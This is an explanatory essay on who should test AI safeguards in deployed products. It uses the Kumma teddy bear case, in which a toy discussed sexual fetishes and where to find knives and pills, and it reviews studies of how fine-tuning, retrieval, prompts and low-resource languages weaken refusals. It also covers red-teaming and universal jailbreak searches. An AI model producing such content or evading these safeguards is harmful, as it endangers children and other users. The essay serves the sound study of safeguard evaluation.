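# Who should validate deployed AI safeguards, and how much deployer testing can catch

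## Safeguards, the parties to a deployment, and kinds of testing

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. Many companies sell products, such as help desks, tutoring apps and talking toys, that run on an AI model made by someone else. These companies depend on safeguards that they did not design and often cannot inspect. They can test the safeguards themselves, rely on the model maker's testing, or look to an outside body, but there is no settled rule on which of these is enough. The case of a teddy bear sold in 2025 involved all three parties: the company selling the product, the model maker and an outside body.

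### The Kumma teddy bear

The Singapore company FoloToy sells Kumma, a $99 plush bear with a speaker inside. A child holds down a button in the paw and talks, and the bear plays back a reply from a large language model, a program that generates text. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the owner could choose another in a web portal.

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of Kumma and other AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought four toys and tested three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. It named likely places to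 find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes advised asking an adult. In the long conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in explicit detail and introduced sexual themes that the researchers had not raised. It also gave instructions for lighting a match, but only after the testers switched the bear to a model from Mistral, a French AI company.

Cross told The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that the researchers had used very basic prompts and no sophisticated hacking. But Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to bring up the term that opened one of the sexual conversations. They also describe the published replies as only a sample, since the toys' answers to the same question varied from one occasion to another. The tests therefore showed what the bear could produce, but not how often a child at play would hear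 it.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025). OpenAI's policies prohibit any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", as quoted in Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*. FoloToy withdrew Kumma and the rest of its AI range, and its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that an internal safety audit was under way (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*, carried by CP24, 2025). The withdrawal seems to have been incomplete, because a news report carried by LexisNexis found the bear still for sale on FoloToy's website after the announcement, now running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance.

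Before the end of the month, FoloToy announced that it was restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". Cross told Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, that a week seemed "on the short side", but that the real question was whether the products performed better. By then the web portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Landymore asked whether it had formally restored FoloToy's access.

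The products did perform better. In December 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches, as Harding notes. In PIRG's next annual round, which covered seven chatbot toys, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo, a Shenzhen company whose talking bunny had also failed in 2025, had promised a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process" too, but its bunny gave sexually explicit answers for a second year. The two companies had announced their reviews in much the same words, and only a repeat test by an outsider showed which toy had improved.

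Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). Amazon went further in December 2026, removing AI toys from its store and introducing safety checks for such products, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

### Provider, deployer and independent tester

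A provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer uses it in its own product or work. In the case of Kumma, a toy bear, OpenAI was the provider and FoloToy was the deployer. PIRG, which neither supplied the model nor sold the toy, was the independent tester.

OpenAI had access to the traffic, and it told PIRG that it monitors its services for policy breaches and gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers have to use those tools, or whether they do. The setting was much harder for OpenAI to observe, because text requests may not show that the replies are coming out of a stuffed animal in a small child's bedroom. A provider may not even know who its deployers are. Alilo advertised its bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct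 relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from the company's domain. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with several providers. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", and only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models.

FoloToy chose the default model, decided which others to offer, controlled the settings and knew that it was selling a teddy bear. It had the complete product, so its staff could have tested it in an hour-long conversation. They could observe GPT-4o's replies but could not examine how OpenAI had trained the model to refuse. Cross, whose own group found the faults, argues in a statement published by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, that many of them "could have been easily spotted" had toy companies looked more diligently. She adds that outsiders have practically no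 idea how the companies test before release.

PIRG, like any buyer, could see only the toys' replies. It could not read FoloToy's instructions to the model or inspect any filter, and it could not determine which model two of the other toys were running. This also limits what outsiders can conclude from Kumma's improvement, because FoloToy changed the choice of models and, by its own account, strengthened its content moderation in the same few weeks. Landymore thought the switch to GPT-5.1 accounted for most of the improvement, which may be right, but testing the finished bear cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

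### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are built into the model. Providers train models to decline certain requests, a method called refusal training, and every product built on the model inherits this behavior. Other safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen what the user sends or what the model returns, and either the provider or the deployer can run them. OpenAI told Harding that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, to help keep its services from harming minors.

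Deployers can add another layer of safeguards by giving the model standing instructions about its role and audience, and by giving customers controls. Curio, which makes a talking rocket named Grok (no relation to the xAI model), lets parents enter a child's age and a custom prompt. Miko, which makes a small wheeled robot, lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases. Kumma had no age setting.

Monitoring comes last, once the product is in use. A provider can watch for breaches across its customers, a deployer can review logs, and a parent can read transcripts where the toy maker offers them, as Curio does.

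The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards against misuse by purpose instead of by place. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep that user out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Refusal training is therefore a system safeguard, and cutting off an account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy's, is an access safeguard.

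The owner's choice of model also affects which safeguards apply. When a parent switched Kumma from GPT-4o to Mistral's model, the bear no longer had OpenAI's refusal training and monitoring, only whatever safeguards FoloToy had added. Testers could therefore learn little about how the bear would behave with Mistral's model by testing it on its default setting.

### How safeguards fail

The simplest failure is a safeguard that is absent or switched off. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for parents to "monitor your child's experience", but Murray and colleagues found it gave no information about the child's use of the bear.

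A misconfigured safeguard exists but does not do its job, often because it covers the wrong part of the product. Miko sold a subscription with screen-time limits. The PIRG testers set a daily limit of 30 minutes and a break reminder every 15 minutes, but its robot kept going past both. According to the small print, the limits applied only to the children's area of the phone app, not to the robot.

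Other safeguards are present and correctly set up but still fail in ordinary use. Kumma's reply to a plain question about where to find knives is one example. Another is a fault in the Miko robot, which sometimes misheard its own name as that of a violent video game and began to talk about the game, even with the user's age set to five. Common Sense Media (2026), another outside tester, judged 27% of the AI toy outputs in its tests inappropriate for children, although every product tested had some protection around sensitive topics.

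Some failures appear only under particular conditions, such as a long conversation or a language in which the provider did little safety training. Kumma's worst replies came in long conversations. In an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. In its usual mode, the Miko robot kept nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but prevented failures that depend on a long conversation.

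A stronger safeguard may fail only against a skilled attacker. The toy tests involved little skilled attack. The closest example is a New York Times reporter's account, cited by Murray and colleagues, of a friend who got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns. The friend prompted the toy more aggressively than PIRG had, and the PIRG researchers doubted that young children could do the same. Attack methods also change, so the AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly after release.

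The sixth failure is that a safeguard can block legitimate requests. A bear that responded to every question by suggesting a grown-up's help would have done very well on PIRG's questions about knives and sex, but would have been useless as a talking toy. Testing for this requires a separate set of harmless questions that the product should answer.

### Kinds of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets a stated claim or specification. FoloToy claimed that its dashboard let parents monitor their child's use, so a tester could talk to the bear and then check the dashboard for a record of the conversation. Validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended use in its real setting. For Kumma, this would mean evidence that the bear is suitable for use at home by young children, who mumble, repeat themselves, wander between subjects and may keep talking for an hour.

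A product can meet its specification and still be unfit for its intended use. Suppose FoloToy's specification had required only that its bear, Kumma, deflect a question about sex at the start of a conversation. Kumma might well have met that requirement, since all three toys tended to dodge mature topics early on, but it would still have been unfit for a child's bedroom.

In acceptance testing, a buyer tests a system against agreed criteria before putting it into use. FoloToy was itself a buyer of access to a model. Before adding GPT-5.1 to the choices in the bear's web portal, it could have agreed with its supplier on what the model must refuse in a children's product, tested for those refusals, and left the model off the list if it failed.

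An ad hoc check has no written test cases and no pass mark set in advance. For example, an employee might take a bear off the shelf and ask it where the matches are. This takes a few minutes and could have caught Kumma's reply about knives. But there is no agreed standard for whether a half-helpful answer followed by "ask an adult" counts as a failure, and a colleague who repeats the check next month will probably ask something else.

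A structured test suite is a recorded, repeatable set of test cases with expected results, a scoring rule and a pass mark. For Kumma, it might contain 200 scripted conversations, some short and some an hour long, in each language in which the bear is sold, plus innocent questions to detect excessive blocking. To pass, the bear might have to give no explicit replies and refuse at most 2% of the innocent questions. Testers would run each conversation several times, because the same question can get different answers, and repeat the whole set whenever FoloToy changed the model.

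Red teaming means trying to make a system fail as a hostile or careless user might. A red team may improvise or work through a recorded list of attacks.

The international software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 defines unscripted testing as testing in which no written test case prescribes the tester's actions. Its definitions appear in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. One kind of unscripted testing is scenario testing, which exercises a sequence of interactions between the product and its users or other systems. For example, a tester might act out a whole bedtime with Kumma. In error guessing, the tester works from knowledge of past failures, and so would ask any new AI toy about matches because earlier toys had failed there. In exploratory testing, the tester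 designs and runs tests on the spot, using what the previous answers revealed. PIRG's researchers did this when they followed up the bear's own suggestions in the long conversations.

The FDA uses "ad-hoc testing" as another name for scenario testing only, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. It recommends that exploratory testers set broad objectives beforehand, with pass or fail criteria for each, but leave the individual steps open. A deployer testing a talking bear could decide in advance that any explicit reply within an hour is a failure, then let the tester say whatever comes to mind.

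## The case for testing by the deployer

Supporters of testing by the deployer argue that a safeguard's behavior depends on the setting where people use it, that only the deployer knows that setting, and that the deployer answers to the people harmed if the safeguard fails. They argue that a provider or an outside laboratory tests a different system from the one the public will use, and has less at stake in the result.

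The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, wrote that regulators should oversee the operators of algorithms rather than the developers, because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The comment appears in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

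The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, made the argument from context in more detail in their 2024 comments on draft federal guidance. They wrote that assessments of a model often fail to predict the risks of products built on it. One reason is that the measure may not suit the product. A model's tendency to agree with its users may indicate manipulative ability in a product that informs personal or political decisions, but it means little in an app that sets reminders. Deployers also adapt models in ways that undo the safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

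### Acceptance testing in engineering

Engineers have a standard procedure for buyers who depend on someone else's design. Suppose a brewery orders a bottling machine. Before the manufacturer builds it, the two companies agree in writing on what it must do, for example fill 200 bottles a minute for eight hours and spoil no more than one in a thousand. This prevents either side from changing the standard once the test results are in.

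When the machine is ready, the brewery's engineers watch it run at the manufacturer's factory. This factory acceptance test comes before shipping because the manufacturer can fix faults most cheaply with its own tools and staff at hand. After installation, the engineers run a site acceptance test with the brewery's own bottles, power supply and operators, because a machine that ran well at the factory may jam on a slightly different bottle. If the machine fails, the contract typically lets the brewery withhold payment, demand a repair and a new test, or, as a last resort, reject it.

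A company building on an AI model can similarly try the model through the provider's interface before committing to it, and later test the finished product with its instructions, documents and filters in place. The right to refuse is weaker here, because a small customer on standard terms can choose another model but can hardly make the provider fix this one. Delivery is also ongoing, since the provider can replace the model after the deployer has tested the service.

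Testing a safeguard at the deployment site is worthwhile only if the setting affects how well it works. Researchers have measured this effect for several choices that deployers commonly make.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples chosen for a particular job. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, each with 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They repeated every training run with five random seeds, which change only the chance elements of training, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case, but it also varied with the seed. With the same data and settings, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests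 after one run and 82% after another. A test of the original model would have missed the change, and a test of another model fine-tuned with the same data and settings would have given only a rough estimate of the share.

The evidence on medical models is more mixed. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,100 high-risk questions on subjects such as poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, but another medical version did so for 4.8%. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond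 benchmark accuracy* (2026), a different medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety-relevant measure.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested whether medical fine-tuning makes models safer. They had models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their base models and found no significant overall safety benefit. A deployer therefore cannot count on medical training to make a model safer. It also cannot guess how much the training has reduced safety, because two medical versions of Llama 3.1 had results as different as 4.8% and 61.2%.

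### Retrieved documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an unmodified model answers from passages found by searching the company's own documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that this can make a model less safe even when the documents are harmless. The researchers asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful paragraphs explain little of this rise, because about 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets the model still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. Models sometimes used harmless material to produce harmful answers, such as a speech promoting climate change denial based on a text about how to counter it. The effect varied greatly between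 models. With safe documents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tried to separate the causes. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. All five were least safe when the answer was in the documents, even though every document came from Wikipedia. On-topic documents without the answer made little difference to most of the models, which suggests that the effect An and colleagues found with safe documents is not general. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which was the third safest model without documents but the least safe with either kind of relevant document. Its ordinary safety score would therefore have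 been a poor guide for a deployer choosing a model to use with such documents.

### Instructions and surrounding software

A deployer's cheapest tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 24 kinds of system prompt. They wanted to know whether instructions make a model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones or only quicker to refuse. For this they used two measures from signal detection theory:

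d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

Instructions mainly changed c. It averaged 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under prompts that put direct answers first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts in all 13 models. A model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at a c of 0.30, compared with 74% and 4% at 0.55. Changes in d′ were small and inconsistent, and depended far more on the model than on the prompt. A toy company that writes stricter instructions for its bear will therefore probably make it refuse more safe requests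 as well as more unsafe ones. The evidence is limited for the three frontier models in the study, which answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt.

Deployers also wrap models in scaffolds, software that breaks up a task or calls the model several times. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six leading models. A scaffold that split each question among several workers lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, but two other scaffolds changed the average by less than one point. The 7.3-point drop is partly an artifact of question format, because splitting the questions removed the answer options from most workers' inputs, and switching between multiple choice and open answers alone moved scores by 5 to 20 points.

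This is evidence that the setting doesn't always matter much. But the averages hid changes in opposite directions. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

### Language

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, assembled 400 openly harmful prompts in English, 228 of them newly written around Nigerian circumstances, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Six models answered all three versions. Native speakers then scored a sample of 2,160 answers, noting separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. The results for English and Yoruba, in percent, were:

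| Model | Refused, English | Harmful, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 | 18 | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 13 | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 34 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Aya 101 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 28 |

GPT-4o Mini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba, and its harmful answers more than doubled. Qwen3 32B rarely understood the Yoruba prompts (last column), so it gave few harmful answers and looks like the safest model in that language. In Pidgin, which it understood well, 28% of its answers were harmful, twice the English share. Gemini 2.0 Flash still understood the prompts and kept most of its refusals, so the loss of refusals is not inevitable. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a deployer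 would have to test them to find out.

### What deployers know and what they can test

Anyanwu and colleagues used human scorers because automated judges are unreliable in these languages. A company selling in Lagos can find Yoruba speakers among its staff and customers more easily than a provider in California can. It also knows what product it is selling, which the provider may not.

But the deployer's knowledge of the setting is incomplete, because customers use products in ways the deployer did not intend. A tester also needs to understand the model, and the developer has what NTIA calls "privileged knowledge" of it. CDT and Data & Society therefore want developers to tell deployers how fragile the safeguards become once someone adapts the model, and to supply testing tools, as Meta and Google have done for their open models.

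Deployers may also lack permission to test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study because the questions would have violated the terms of service and they wanted to avoid a ban. Li and colleagues did put their dangerous medical questions to commercial models, so this obstacle doesn't always prevent testing. But a small company whose whole product runs on one account has more to lose than a university laboratory, and would be wise to get the provider's consent first.

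Testing also takes skill. Untrained staff are limited in what they can test by hand, and automated scoring can mislead. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three automated judges on the same answers. On questions about fraud and scams, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers as unsafe, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 16.2%. A bank that picked ShieldGemma would have seen almost no unsafe answers on the subject it cared about. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword would have changed the findings in four of five cases.

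Money is a weaker objection, because a deployer has to test only one product, usually with one model and one set of instructions, and can spend its whole budget there. Gupta and Tanwisuth cut their samples for frontier models because of the cost, and Anyanwu and colleagues scored only 30% of their answers, but these researchers were comparing many models under many conditions.

### Who answers for the harm

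FoloToy's whole AI range was off sale for a time because of Kumma's failure. The company that sells a toy under its own name also faces parents' anger, in addition to any legal consequences. Supporters of deployer testing see these risks as a reason to trust the company with the testing.

The same company also earns nothing until it launches its product. FoloToy allowed a week for its review, and Alilo's bunny failed again a year after Alilo had promised a review. Answering for harm encourages careful testing only if someone is likely to notice the harm and trace it to the product, and in these cases it took an outside consumer group to do so.

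The comparison with engineering also favors the deployer less than it first appears to. The brewery judges a machine that another company built, under a contract that both sides hold, whereas a deployer testing its finished product is partly judging its own work, since it wrote the instructions and chose the documents. It could lower the pass mark as the launch date approaches without anyone outside the company knowing. Responsibility for harm is thus a good reason to make the deployer ensure that testing happens, but a weaker reason to let its product team run the tests and set the pass mark. A cautious company could give that job to separate staff or hire an outside tester.

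### Writing criteria for one use

Critics of acceptance testing for AI can fairly ask what the buyer should test against. A brewery can describe nearly everything a bottling machine should do, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, which will respond to almost any text on any subject.

But a deployer only has to judge whether the model is acceptable for its own use, not for every use. The UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* applies this idea to public bodies that build or buy AI systems. Teams set targets during planning, such as a maximum acceptable error rate, and test under conditions that reflect real use. Senior managers then use the results to decide whether to go ahead. The amount of testing depends on the risk, so a tool that corrects typing errors needs much less than one that diagnoses illness.

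Suppose a pharmacy chain in Lagos wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions from its medicine leaflets. It could write 200 dangerous questions and 200 ordinary ones, each in English, Yoruba and Pidgin. It might require the chatbot to give no dangerous advice on the first set and to answer at least 95% of the second correctly. Pharmacists would check the content, and native speakers would check that the chatbot had understood the questions. The chain would run the test on the finished product, with the leaflets connected and the final instructions in place, because the studies above found that either can change the result.

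Such criteria cover the uses the pharmacy foresees. Customers will ask about other things, and a model may bring up a subject unprompted, as Kumma did with sex. The pharmacy can write a general rule, such as no advice beyond the leaflets, but its 1,200 questions are only a sample of the situations in which the chatbot might break that rule. It can reduce the range of untested situations by restricting the product, for example with a filter that rejects questions unrelated to medicines, though the filter would also reject some harmless ones.

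The pharmacy would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model, because a later version can be less safe. On Li and colleagues' medical questions, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 4.1% of the time.

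## The case for relying on the provider's testing and attestations

People who favor relying on the provider argue that it should test safeguards on everyone's behalf and give deployers an attestation, a formal statement that a safeguard exists or meets a standard. A pharmacy that tests its own chatbot sees only the replies. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous question, the staff cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the question, or how close it came to getting through. The provider can tell, and it can also switch safeguards off one at a time, watch for misuse across all its customers, and hire specialists whom few pharmacies could afford.

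### What only the provider can test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested the model, shows how much a provider can learn by removing safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, counted in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking on, it succeeded on 10.0% in the first round and 0% after OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. A customer could have measured only the last two figures, and would not have known whether the attack failed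 because of the safeguards or because the model could not do the tasks.

Outsiders need the provider's help to test a model without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and it warns that the results do not describe the models in public deployment. These tests measure what a safeguard has to block, and a provider needs separate tests to find out how well the safeguard blocks it.

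Providers can also check their filters directly. When OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult examples of high-risk conversations, the system flagged 94.8% of those on biology and 80.6% of those on cybersecurity. Deployers cannot calculate such figures for a filter whose decisions they never see.

The provider's largest advantage may be its access to real user conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automated grader then looked for prohibited content. OpenAI forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. When it tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way, the simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. A deployer with 400 test questions could not reliably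 detect so small a change, because it would expect less than one violation from either model. But OpenAI used only text conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data, so the forecast is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a talking bear or at a pharmacy.

Four private red-teaming organizations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI showed them the monitor's reasoning and the filters' labels, which real attackers would not see, so they could look for weak points systematically. Providers can also offer the public cash rewards for successful attacks, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters.

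All this is expensive, but the provider can spread the cost across its customers. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, OpenAI's automated search would have cost $700,000, or $70 each if split among 10,000 customers. When the provider fixes a fault in a shared safeguard, every customer who uses it benefits at once.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute wrote its principles for developers of the most advanced models. They divide the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps:

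1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. It can start from its usage policy, turning a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. It should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved.
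3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red teaming of the whole system or of single parts, from fixed sets of test questions, or from automated attacks. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. It plans regular reassessments after launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough and writes down why. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

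A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how strong a safeguard has to be. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute uses a worked example to address which measurements of a safeguard should count and what thresholds would justify a release.

### From red teaming to a release decision

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk, T, by helping novices cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as taking more than two weeks.

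Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red teamer, relating hours of effort to requests fulfilled. Banning red teamers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer only tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds to their hours the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, as estimated by a separate team.

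The developer then converts effort into risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

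Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing attackers down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is a number of requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day without obstacles, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. "Pre" and "post" refer to the assistant before and after the developer adds safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and would ask for 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evasion adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 90. If 40% of novices would persist for 30 days and 5% for 90, the safeguards reduce the share who get all 300 answers from 40% to 5%.

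The developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below a threshold, T. Red teaming continues after release, and if the forecast risk approaches T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass T.

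They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many based on expert judgment. Google DeepMind's plan for managing the risks of advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), identifies the same weakness. It would give red teams advantages over real attackers, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, but it acknowledges that relating the red teams' results to overall risk needs more research.

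A more basic problem for many deployers is that the method suits harms that take many requests over days or weeks. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to apply where a few requests can do significant damage. Kumma could harm a child with a single explicit reply, and the child would not have been trying to evade the safeguards. A toy company needs to know how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use, which is closer to what OpenAI estimated from its ChatGPT traffic.

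### Forms of attestation

Most deployers will never see the tests themselves, only a document about them. Five common kinds differ in who vouches for what:

| Form | Who signs | What the signer asserts | Failure rate of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The provider publishes it under its own name, usually without a personal signature | How it tested a model and what it found | Often, on the provider's own test sets |
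| Contractual warranty | The provider, in its contract with the customer | That the service will meet stated terms | Only if the parties write one into the contract |
| Supplier's declaration | An authorized person at the provider | That a named product meets named requirements | Only if the requirements include one |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accounting firm, alongside a statement by the provider's management | That the provider's controls, for example over security and confidentiality, meet set criteria | Normally none |
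| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | That the organization's system for managing AI meets the standard | None |

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the advantage of coming from an outside auditor, but they concern how the provider runs its organization. An auditor might confirm that the provider tested every model before release without judging the quality of the tests or the models' results. These documents are useful to a deployer worried about its customers' data, but they are not evidence that an AI toy will refuse to discuss sex.

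A supplier's declaration could come closer to what deployers need, because it concerns a particular product. But the declaration has to state that the product meets a requirement, and a suitable requirement is hard to find. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the British research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models.

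System cards contain the most figures, but deployers can easily misread them. On a set of difficult prompts about gore, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided prohibited output 70.8% of the time, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI built the set from cases that its earlier models had handled badly and ran it without the surrounding safeguards, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A deployer can use the figures to compare the two models but not to predict how often its own product will fail. Shorter documents may give fewer figures. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol in its *Safety overview* (2026), but it gives no failure rate there and refers readers to the full system card.

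### An attestation a deployer could use

GovAI recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, since they may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. For the Lagos pharmacy chain considering a medicines chatbot, an attestation along these lines might read as follows (the model and all the figures are invented):

| Item | Statement |
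|---|---|
| Version | Model M, release of October 1, 2026 |
| Configuration | Provider's input and output filters on at default settings; no fine-tuning; no attached documents |
| Threat | A customer without technical skill who asks for dangerous medical advice, knowingly or not |
| Test effort | 10,000 dangerous and 10,000 ordinary medical questions in English; five specialists spent 40 hours each trying to defeat the safeguards |
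| Result | Dangerous advice in reply to 20 dangerous questions (0.2%); refusal of 300 ordinary questions (3%); two successful attacks, one of which still works |
| Known gaps | No tests in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin, with attached documents, or in conversations of more than 20 messages |
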